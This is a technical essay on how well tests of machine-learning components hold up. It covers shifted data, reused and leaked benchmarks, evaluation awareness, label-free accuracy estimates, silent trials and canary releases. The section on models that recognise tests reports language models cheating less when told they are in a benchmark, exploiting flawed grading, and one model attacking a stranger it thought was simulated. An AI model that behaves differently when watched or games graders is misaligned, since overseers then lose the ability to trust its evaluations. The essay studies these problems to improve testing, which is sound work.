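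In the earlier ranking of shifts, 20% of slides had a heavier stain and 5% were blurred. If these are independent, 1% of slides have both, so a random sample of 400 would contain about four. Even if the classifier got every such slide wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. The team can instead choose slides that combine several conditions. One blurred, heavily stained slide from the new scanner covers three pairs of conditions, so covering all the pairs this way takes far fewer slides than testing each pair separately.

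### Failures between components

Probes of a single component can also miss faults that appear only when it is part of a larger system. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend testing the combined system because errors can compound in ways that separate tests don't detect. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise advises against studying safety apart from the application.

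Suppose another program chooses which part of each slide the classifier sees, and is right 95% of the time. In the classifier's probe, pathologists chose the part by hand, and the classifier was 97% accurate. Its accuracy on badly chosen parts is unknown, so the accuracy of the whole system could be anywhere from 0.95 × 97% ≈ 92%, if the classifier gets all of those wrong, to 92% + 5% = 97%, if it gets them all right. Both programs might also perform worse under the same new stain, and then even the 95% would no longer apply.

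A system can fail even when each part meets its own contract. The tumour classifier's contract requires it to decline to diagnose an unknown type of tumour and refer the slide to a pathologist. The classifier passes its probe by doing this, but if the hospital's record system treats an empty diagnosis as "no tumour found", the patient is sent home. Only a test that follows a slide from the scanner to the patient's record would catch this.

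A recent case with driverless cars shows that a strong overall record can coexist with a serious recurring fault. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an imminent hazard to public safety and barred Waymo's cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) mentions a widely shared clip of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* California's ban),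 but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The crash record is compatible with the ban because it counts injuries over all kinds of driving. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody adds a few miles without an injury to the record, even if it came close to a road worker.

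None of these reports establishes what Waymo had tested or which part of its system was at fault. Failures like these could occur even if each part worked correctly. For example, a vision system could detect a slow patrol car and a planner could follow its rule of overtaking slow cars, but overtaking would be wrong if the officer was deliberately holding back traffic. The vision system would pass a probe that tested it alone.

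Construction zones were also a known problem. According to Technopolis News, the incidents continued despite an earlier restriction and the steps Waymo took after similar incidents on 18 May. A team that repairs a fault of this kind needs to replay the recorded incident and also test the whole system on new versions of it, with different cones, lighting, lanes and worker behaviour.

### Why a pass always rests on an assumption

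No team can close every gap by adding probes. For any finite suite and any component f that passes it, we can define a component g that gives the same answers as f on every input in the suite and a wrong answer on every other input. The two have identical test results, so the results alone can't show which one the team has. Nobody would train g on purpose, but a network that reads ink marks is a milder version of it. To conclude anything about new inputs, the team has to assume something about how those inputs relate to the tested ones.

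The simplest assumption is that the inputs a component receives in use come from the same distribution as the probe. This is reasonable for next month's slides at the second hospital, as long as the laboratory changes nothing.

A broader assumption is that each new setting is a mixture of settings the team has tested. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theory that made this assumption. The error rate in the new setting is then a weighted average of the tested ones, so it can't exceed the largest. If a component's error rates at three hospitals are 3%, 5% and 8%, its error rate on any mixture of their cases is at most 8%. But this limit doesn't apply to a hospital that uses a stain none of the three use, because its cases aren't a mixture of theirs.

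A team can also assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of all the hospitals that might use the component. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves a result of this kind, in which good performance on most of the observed settings carries over to a new one from the same source. The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of slides. If a classifier passes at every sampled hospital, and each result is accurate, the earlier formula for clean cases, with hospitals in place of slides, gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the share of hospitals where it would fail. With one hospital, the bound is 95%, so a single pass is almost no evidence about hospitals in general, even if it involved 100,000 slides. With ten hospitals, the bound is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Test hospitals are also rarely a random sample, since a hospital can take part only if it has digital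 slides and staff with time to label them.

Developers sometimes try to avoid these assumptions by building a component that uses only the causes of the outcome, but they then have to assume that a causal mechanism will keep working when its surroundings change, which is difficult to verify. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined an earlier comparison in which models that used every feature predicted outcomes such as income better in new settings than models restricted to causal features. They found that several features labelled causal in that comparison had some of the least stable relations with the outcome. Either the labels were wrong or some unmeasured factor was influencing both the feature and the outcome.

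*Towards Rigorously Tested & Reliable Machine Learning for Health* makes the same general point about medicine: nobody observes a model's performance at every hospital that might use it, so claims about the unobserved hospitals need further assumptions. A team can at least record its assumption next to each pass in a form that somebody can check later. For example, a laboratory can check the assumption "The stain will stay between the two strengths we tested" by measuring the stain every morning. If a third hospital's stain is outside that range, the team knows before the first diagnosis that the earlier pass doesn't cover that hospital.

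## How reuse and test recognition weaken a suite

A pass also depends on how often the team has used the probe before. Once promotion depends on the 400 slides from the second hospital, developers will favour any change that raises the score on them, including changes that help nowhere else. This can happen without cheating. Developers may keep whichever version scores best, add training images that resemble the ones it got wrong, or train on a public collection that happens to contain the probe.

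### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose the team trains 20 versions of its tumour classifier, and each would be right on 88% of the second hospital's slides in the long run. On a sample of 400, a version's score varies around 88% with a standard deviation of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 91%, although it is no better than the other 19. With five versions, its score would exceed the mean by about 1.9 points, and with 100, by about 4.1. If the contract requires 90%, each version has a 12% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will pass is 93%.

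Real versions make many of the same mistakes on the same slides, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the winner's excess falls from 3.0 points to about 2.1.

Versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points around 88%, with independent sampling errors as before. The winner will then score about 92.8% on average, but its true accuracy will be about 90.9%. Choosing by the probe still gave the team a better classifier than most of the others. But reporting 92.8% as its accuracy would be a mistake, because a score on the slides used to pick the winner isn't a fair measure of it.

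Researchers who compare training methods have the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that some papers on unfamiliar domains didn't explain how settings such as the learning rate were chosen, so readers couldn't rule out that the test data had been used. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods under the same selection rules, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. They warn that differences in tuning can look like differences between methods.

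### Training data that resemble the probes

A team whose classifier fails on heavy stains might add artificially darkened copies of its training slides. This is a sensible fix if the hospital's stains are darker. But a probe made by similar darkening is then no longer far from the training data, so passing it is weak evidence that the classifier can handle other colour changes.

Leaving the exact test alteration out of training isn't enough to prevent this. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on photographs overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. These networks handled motion blur much better than an ordinary network did, though they had never seen it, because overlaid copies look like blur. Training on colour changes gave no such gain. A few similar training images can be enough.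 When the researchers mixed impulse noise into the training images, errors on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it.

They then made ten new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both sets. The table shows by how many percentage points each way of altering the training images reduced the error compared with ordinary training.

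| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned mix of colour and shape changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (several alterations blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C but about four points apart on the new corruptions. The new set wasn't simply harder, since five other networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline on it. Some of the remaining benefit was also narrow. Without two of the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. (The figures for DeepAugment are less comparable because that network came ready-made,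 with different training settings.)

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) is more optimistic. It found that methods that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on real blurry photographs, even when the methods' alterations did not overlap with ImageNet-C's. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over to real conditions only when these resemble the synthetic ones. ImageNet-C includes several kinds of blur, so one would expect gains on it to carry over to real blur.

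### Leaked test items

Language models learn from web text, which contains many public tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants. It gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in their original order and with the reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". None of this text was in the input. Across all runs, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%.

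When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower figure probably understates ERNIE's ability, since it would have solved some of those items anyway. But the check misses items that a model saw in training but didn't reproduce word for word.

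Developers can search their training data for text that matches test items, but Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that paraphrased or translated items get past this search. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on such items could match GPT-4's score on the test.

For agents, the hidden grading rules can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an automatic judge to count the tasks on which a model stated rules it had not received. By that count, Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on nine of 63 tasks and its predecessor on one. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a chorale, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so this could be an educated guess, but the increase from one task to nine is harder to explain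 by guessing.

The most direct check is to write a replacement test, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did for GSM8K with the new school problems mentioned earlier. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the worst models did 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger drops, but the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorisation seems to be only part of the explanation.

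Newer results for agents show larger drops. On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. To find out, researchers would need a model that had never trained on anything like the originals.

### Why old image tests have held up

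The history of image classification is more reassuring. Researchers chose models by their scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, so they had many chances to overfit the test sets. Yet Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy on the original test sets and accuracy on newly collected versions, and models kept almost the same ranking. If years of selection had mostly favored models that were lucky on the old images, the leading models should have lost their lead on the new ones.

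One likely reason is the size of the test sets. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score, on average, only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. For the best of 20 classifiers on 400 slides, the excess was three points. Reuse therefore makes a small probe unreliable much sooner than a large benchmark, and ImageNet's success is weak evidence that a few hundred slides can be reused indefinitely.

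These results also concern models that had not trained on the test images. They are good evidence that choosing among models does limited harm when the test is large, but they don't show that leaked items are harmless.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness", and their several ways of measuring it give very different figures.

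One way to measure test recognition is to ask models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted.

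Models mention being tested much less often in their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Measurements from inside the model give higher figures. Anthropic's auditors used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. They found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness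 changed behaviour, or in which direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. But peralice's LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This is one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

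Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect objectives moved its success rate in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly had the largest gaps.

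*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attempted fewer unauthorised attacks in simulated security exercises than Mythos 5 did, but more often said they might be in an alignment test. The institute therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

### Artificial probes and tests of conduct

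Artificial-looking probes are the easiest to recognise because a single giveaway is enough, such as a placeholder company name or a conveniently visible password. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the institute's exercises that its tool results were fabricated. OOD probes of conduct are at particular risk because they deliberately depart from ordinary use, which can itself suggest a test. After the trap task, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a public programming task with accidental flaws in its grading, and the model exploited them. A low rate of cheating on obvious traps may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

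Recognizing a test matters less when the test measures perception than when it measures conduct. A classifier doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and a model that does still can't use that knowledge to see cell nuclei hidden by a blur. Such a model could deliberately do worse, though, so tests of dangerous abilities need some protection against this. In a test of conduct, the model can usually act either way, and the tester wants to know which it will choose. Its beliefs about who is watching and whether anyone could be harmed can directly affect that choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier Claude model's awareness of being tested rose most in scenarios such as resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

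Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. A model that attacks a stranger because it wrongly believes the stranger is simulated would do real damage if it made the same mistake in use. Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in the incident that led to the institute's investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour can be impossible to interpret. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

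### Keeping a suite usable

The strongest protection against selection is a sealed final set. The team could use 200 of its slides to compare versions and find faults, and open the other 200 only for the version it wants to promote. The score on the sealed slides is unbiased, but its standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points because the set is half the size. If the version fails and developers study its errors, the set is no longer sealed and the next attempt needs new slides.

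The sealed test set should include kinds of shift that developers have not seen, as well as unseen items. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing on some corruptions and testing on dissimilar ones. For the tumour classifier, developers might work with stains from two laboratories while the gate tests on stains from a third.

Developers can also make many choices without using the probe. If their training slides come from several hospitals, they can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the rest, and pick the settings that perform best on average across the left-out hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this method, which assumes that new hospitals resemble the existing ones about as much as those resemble each other. It also multiplies the amount of training by the number of hospitals.

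A probe stays useful longer when developers get limited feedback from it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed selection on the test domain, they limited each method to 20 scores, each from the end of a training run, and still did not consider the results a valid benchmark. They also mention adding random noise to each score before developers see it. On 400 slides, noise with a standard deviation of two points would raise the total uncertainty from 1.6 to 2.6 points, which is a large loss of precision for a small probe. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals less, but developers then can't see what to repair. A team with a separate open set for diagnosis can keep the gate's feedback brief.

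Private probes guard against leakage. The replacement for GSM8K stayed private until the best open models passed 95% or June 2025, whichever came first. But outsiders can't find wrong labels in items they can't see. Testing another company's model through an API also sends that company the questions, and even a published description of a probe may be enough to change a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about tests in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

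Rotation replaces test items before reuse makes them unreliable. Yang and colleagues call for exams that are used only once, but 400 new slides a month would mean 4,800 a year for the pathologists to label. Replacing 100 at a time takes less work. The component already in use must also be tested on each new batch, or a lower score caused by harder slides will look like a worse component. For language models, software can easily fill templates with new numbers, but developers can train on the templates.

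Inputs from real use are the best answer to test recognition. In one method from OpenAI researchers, which Li and colleagues examined, the tester takes a real conversation, deletes the model's last reply and has the new model write its own. The earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that this style affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they had replaced its last nine messages, so they advise using conversations from the same family of models. Real conversations also raise privacy problems and come without correct answers. Dangerous situations are rare in them. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the right kind of temptation, the tester must search about three million to find 300 cases for a probe.

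Before relying on a probe designed to resemble real use, a team can mix its transcripts with real ones and ask the model which are tests. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the model can't distinguish them, provided it answers honestly. A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model will recognize tests unprompted, but it is a good reason to rewrite the probe or give less weight to a pass.

All of this requires a log of which versions were tested on each probe and when, and of which developers saw the items and which saw only the score. If the log shows that 20 versions were compared on the same slides, the reviewer knows to ask for a fresh sample before accepting the top-scoring version's 91%.

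## Evidence that fills the gaps: unlabelled data, limited release and runtime detection

A third hospital could probably export 5,000 slides from its archive in a day, but its pathologists might need months to label them. In the meantime, the team can run its classifiers on the unlabelled slides and compare their predictions, which is sometimes enough to estimate the classifiers' accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

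Two classifiers agree on a slide if they give it the same diagnosis, so measuring agreement takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied pairs of neural networks on shifts that show accuracy on the line, the nearly straight relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They plotted each pair's agreement on the shifted data against its agreement on familiar data. The points again lay close to a line on the probit scale, usually with about the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. A team can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

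1. Measure each classifier's accuracy on labelled slides from the original hospital.
2. Measure how often each pair of classifiers agrees on those slides, and how often it agrees on the third hospital's unlabelled slides.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
4. Put a classifier's ID accuracy into the same formula to estimate its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of the original hospital's slides and 88% of the third hospital's, and another pair agrees on 90% and 80%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.33. For a classifier with an ID accuracy of 97%, the formula gives 0.92 × 1.88 − 0.33 = 1.40, or an accuracy of about 92% at the third hospital.

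Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. Their more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often each pair of classifiers agrees on the new data. If two classifiers agree less often there than the line predicts, ALine-D lowers its estimate of their average accuracy. With at least three classifiers, it can solve for the accuracy of each one.

The table compares ALine-D with ATC, a method based on confidence. ATC sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of familiar images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. It then predicts that accuracy on new images will equal the share of them above the same cut-off. Errors are averages in percentage points.

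| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from an unseen hospital) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

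A team can check the fit without labels, and on Camelyon17 the low R² would have been a reason to doubt the estimates. But the estimates can be wrong even when the fit is good. On CIFAR-10.2 both lines fit almost perfectly, yet their slopes differed (0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy), and the estimates were off by about four points. If the contract requires 90% and the estimate is 92%, an error of that size could reverse the decision.

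Whether the method works also depends on the kind of model. For random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques, the agreement line didn't match the accuracy line. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model can be too alike, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the only reliable way to make them differ enough was to give each copy a different random final layer before fine-tuning. Combining models pretrained on different data can also work. A team with a single network can compare copies saved during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on one CIFAR-10 shift and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

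Agreement can't expose a mistake that all the classifiers share. If they all treat ink marks as a sign of cancer, they will agree on inked slides whether or not the tissue is cancerous. They will also still agree if the third hospital uses different diagnostic criteria.

### The suitability filter

At a stage gate, the team may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is at most m points below its accuracy on labelled test data. The team chooses m in advance.

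The filter computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each image, including the highest class probability, the gap between the top two class scores, and entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. A logistic regression turns these signals into a probability that the classifier is right about that image. Developers train the regression on a separate set of labelled images from the original source. The average probability over a dataset is the classifier's estimated accuracy on that dataset.

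A one-sided Welch's t-test then compares the averages for the test data and the user's data. The null hypothesis is

estimated accuracy on user data < estimated accuracy on test data − m

so the classifier is presumed unsuitable until the data show otherwise. If the p-value is 0.05 or lower, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", which can mean either that accuracy has fallen or that the sample is too small.

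Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with m set to zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the 8,400 or so experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three points. A filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have done equally well on those, but this one also returned "suitable" in more than 80% of cases where accuracy had risen by over three points. For smaller rises, it often returned "inconclusive". This is weaker evidence than the number of experiments suggests, because the experiments reused 46 sets of user images and three trained classifiers in different combinations.

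The t-test allows for chance differences between images but not for a fault in the estimated probabilities. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 92% on the test data and 86% at the new hospital, but the regression estimates 92% and 90%. With m = 3 and enough slides, the filter will label the classifier suitable, although its accuracy has fallen by six points.

To correct this, Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the user's data and adjusting the margin:

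m′ = m + Δtest − Δuser

where each Δ is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy. Here m′ = 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, so the estimate at the new hospital would have to reach 93% before the filter could pass the classifier. By then the team has labelled slides and can estimate accuracy there directly. The adjusted filter is more useful for later batches from the same hospital, as long as the regression's error stays about the same.

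### Where estimates without labels fail

Most other methods also rely on the classifier's own confidence, which distribution shifts tend to distort. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li and Kamnitsas (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large outside model and measures how closely the classifier agrees with a blend of both models' predictions.

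Importance weighting uses labels the team already has. It gives more weight to the original slides that resemble the new ones, then calculates accuracy on the weighted set. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods usually assume that P(Y | X) is unchanged. The weighting also needs some original slides that resemble the new ones, so it can't help with a stain that appears in none of the original slides.

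In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows part of the results for three of the four best methods. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its answer when the tester slightly alters an image.

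| Shifted data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Objects against new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 |

Most methods worked well on synthetic corruptions, the most common test in earlier research, but many failed on natural shifts. On Camelyon17, a team choosing models by agreement would have tended to pick the worse ones. These correlations measure only how well the methods rank models, not how closely they estimate accuracy.

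Yu and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations are the cause. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Confidence is then highest where the models are wrong. To check this, they split another dataset by category into subgroups without strong spurious correlations, and five methods still ranked models reasonably well there.

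Label shift probably adds to the failure on CelebA. One method compares the mix of a model's answers with the mix of labels in familiar data and treats a large difference as a bad sign. But the test images show only blond men, so a perfect model would answer "blond" every time and look worse than a model that kept to the usual mix. The method's rank correlation was −0.92.

### Ranking models without any data from the new setting

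Sometimes the team doesn't even have unlabelled slides, for example when it wants to choose a classifier before any hospital has signed up. Mahbub and Biswas designed STAMP for this situation. It is based on the idea that a robust model's output should change little between two images of the same thing and a lot between images of different things.

For chest X-rays, they used 2,000 pairs of images of the same patient, taken at nearby visits, and 2,000 pairs of images from different patients. Each model gives an image 14 numbers, one for each condition. They measured the squared distance between the outputs for the two images in a pair and calculated

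STAMP = 1 − (average distance within same-patient pairs / average distance within random pairs)

If these averages are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. The method doesn't work for a model that ignores the images and always gives the same output, because there would be no distances to compare.

Across 44 models trained or adapted on one American collection, the rank correlation between STAMP and performance was 0.84 to 0.86 on three other collections. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas based the score on the pneumonia output alone. They report that STAMP beat both ATC and agreement on the line, although those methods used images from the new collections.

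However, an ordinary benchmark did just as well. Ranking the same models by their AUROC on the original collection gave an average correlation of 0.727 across the four collections, compared with 0.715 for STAMP. STAMP still added some information, because it partly predicted which models would do better or worse than expected from their benchmark AUROC. The results on photographs are stronger. Among 27 ImageNet models, STAMP's correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.98, and 0.95 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy.

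STAMP produces a ranking rather than an accuracy, and the ranking is the same for every hospital because it uses no information about the new hospital. The pairs can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that relies on a chest tube will give consistent predictions if the tube stays in place between two visits, while a model that correctly detects a patient's recovery between visits will lose points.

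All these methods can fail for reasons that the team can state in advance:

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | Shifts that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the line | Unlabelled new slides and at least three neural networks | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | New diagnostic criteria, or a misleading cue that all the networks use |
| Suitability filter | Unlabelled new slides and two labelled sets of original slides | The output signals indicate errors equally well in both settings | Overconfidence on a new scanner, or a different mix of diagnoses |
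| Importance weighting | Unlabelled new slides and labelled original ones | Similar slides have the same chance of each diagnosis | New criteria, or a stain missing from the original slides |
| STAMP | Pairs of original images | Consistency at the original hospital carries over to others | New criteria, or a different set of conditions to diagnose |

None of these methods can detect a change in diagnostic criteria, because their results would be the same before and after the change. They are a sensible way to decide which hospital's slides to label first. A low estimate is a good reason to delay promotion, but a high estimate is not strong enough evidence to replace a probe that the contract requires.

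### Running in parallel

A team can learn more by running the classifier on the hospital's live data while hiding its output from the doctors. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and Lavin and colleagues include it as shadow testing at Level 8 of their readiness levels.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. They then ran it silently in the clinic from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney examinations. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off it classified every kidney as obstructed.

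The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed. Adding each patient's age and kidney side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the usual preparation steps did not remove the difference. When the researchers saved the prepared images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After they retrained the model on both sets of data, the AUROC was 0.91 in another silent trial.

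Probes for age, kidney and make of scanner would have missed this fault if the testers had prepared all the images in the original way. The fault was training/serving skew, the kind of software mismatch that Breck and colleagues warned about, and the live connection exposed it before it could affect a patient. Silent running can also reveal mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for connecting models to medical records, gives the example of excluding patients using facts known only after the model has to make its prediction.

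A silent trial eventually needs correct answers to compare with the software's outputs. Kwong and colleagues got theirs by recording which patients went on to have surgery. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was clinically true. Without that check, a silent trial can show that the software runs and produces plausible outputs, but not that the outputs are correct. There were no formal guidelines, a gap that Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

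The risk to patients is low but not zero, so the team should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output points to a tumour that the doctors seem to have missed. Parallel copies can also interfere with the live system. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, two versions share a cache, a store of recent results, and the extra requests make the new version look faster than it is.

Silent running can't show how people respond to the output. Doctors might trust the classifier too much, ignore it, or spend longer on each slide. The limitation is more serious for agents. An agent running in parallel can't be allowed to send its emails or make its payments, so after the first blocked action the team can't know what would have happened next.

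### Releasing to a small share of users

A limited release, or canary release, lets the new component affect real work, but only for some users and for a limited time. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, it raises the overall failure rate by just one percentage point, and the engineers can withdraw it.

One percentage point is easy to miss in the overall figures, so the team has to record results separately for each version. Google also advises running the old and new versions at the same time. If the team replaced the old version on a Monday and compared the results with the weekend's, it could mistake a difference in users for a difference in software. The release has to last long enough to include busy hours and less common kinds of request.

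These methods work best when failures are frequent and visible within minutes, but diagnostic errors are infrequent and take longer to discover. Suppose the third hospital handles 100 slides a day, sends 5% of them to a new classifier and leaves the rest with the old one. If the old classifier's error rate is 3% and the new one's is 6%, the hospital needs about 500 slides from the new classifier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 100 days and cause about 15 extra wrong diagnoses, some of which might not be discovered for months. The hospital could avoid most of that harm by having a pathologist check every diagnosis from the new classifier during the trial.

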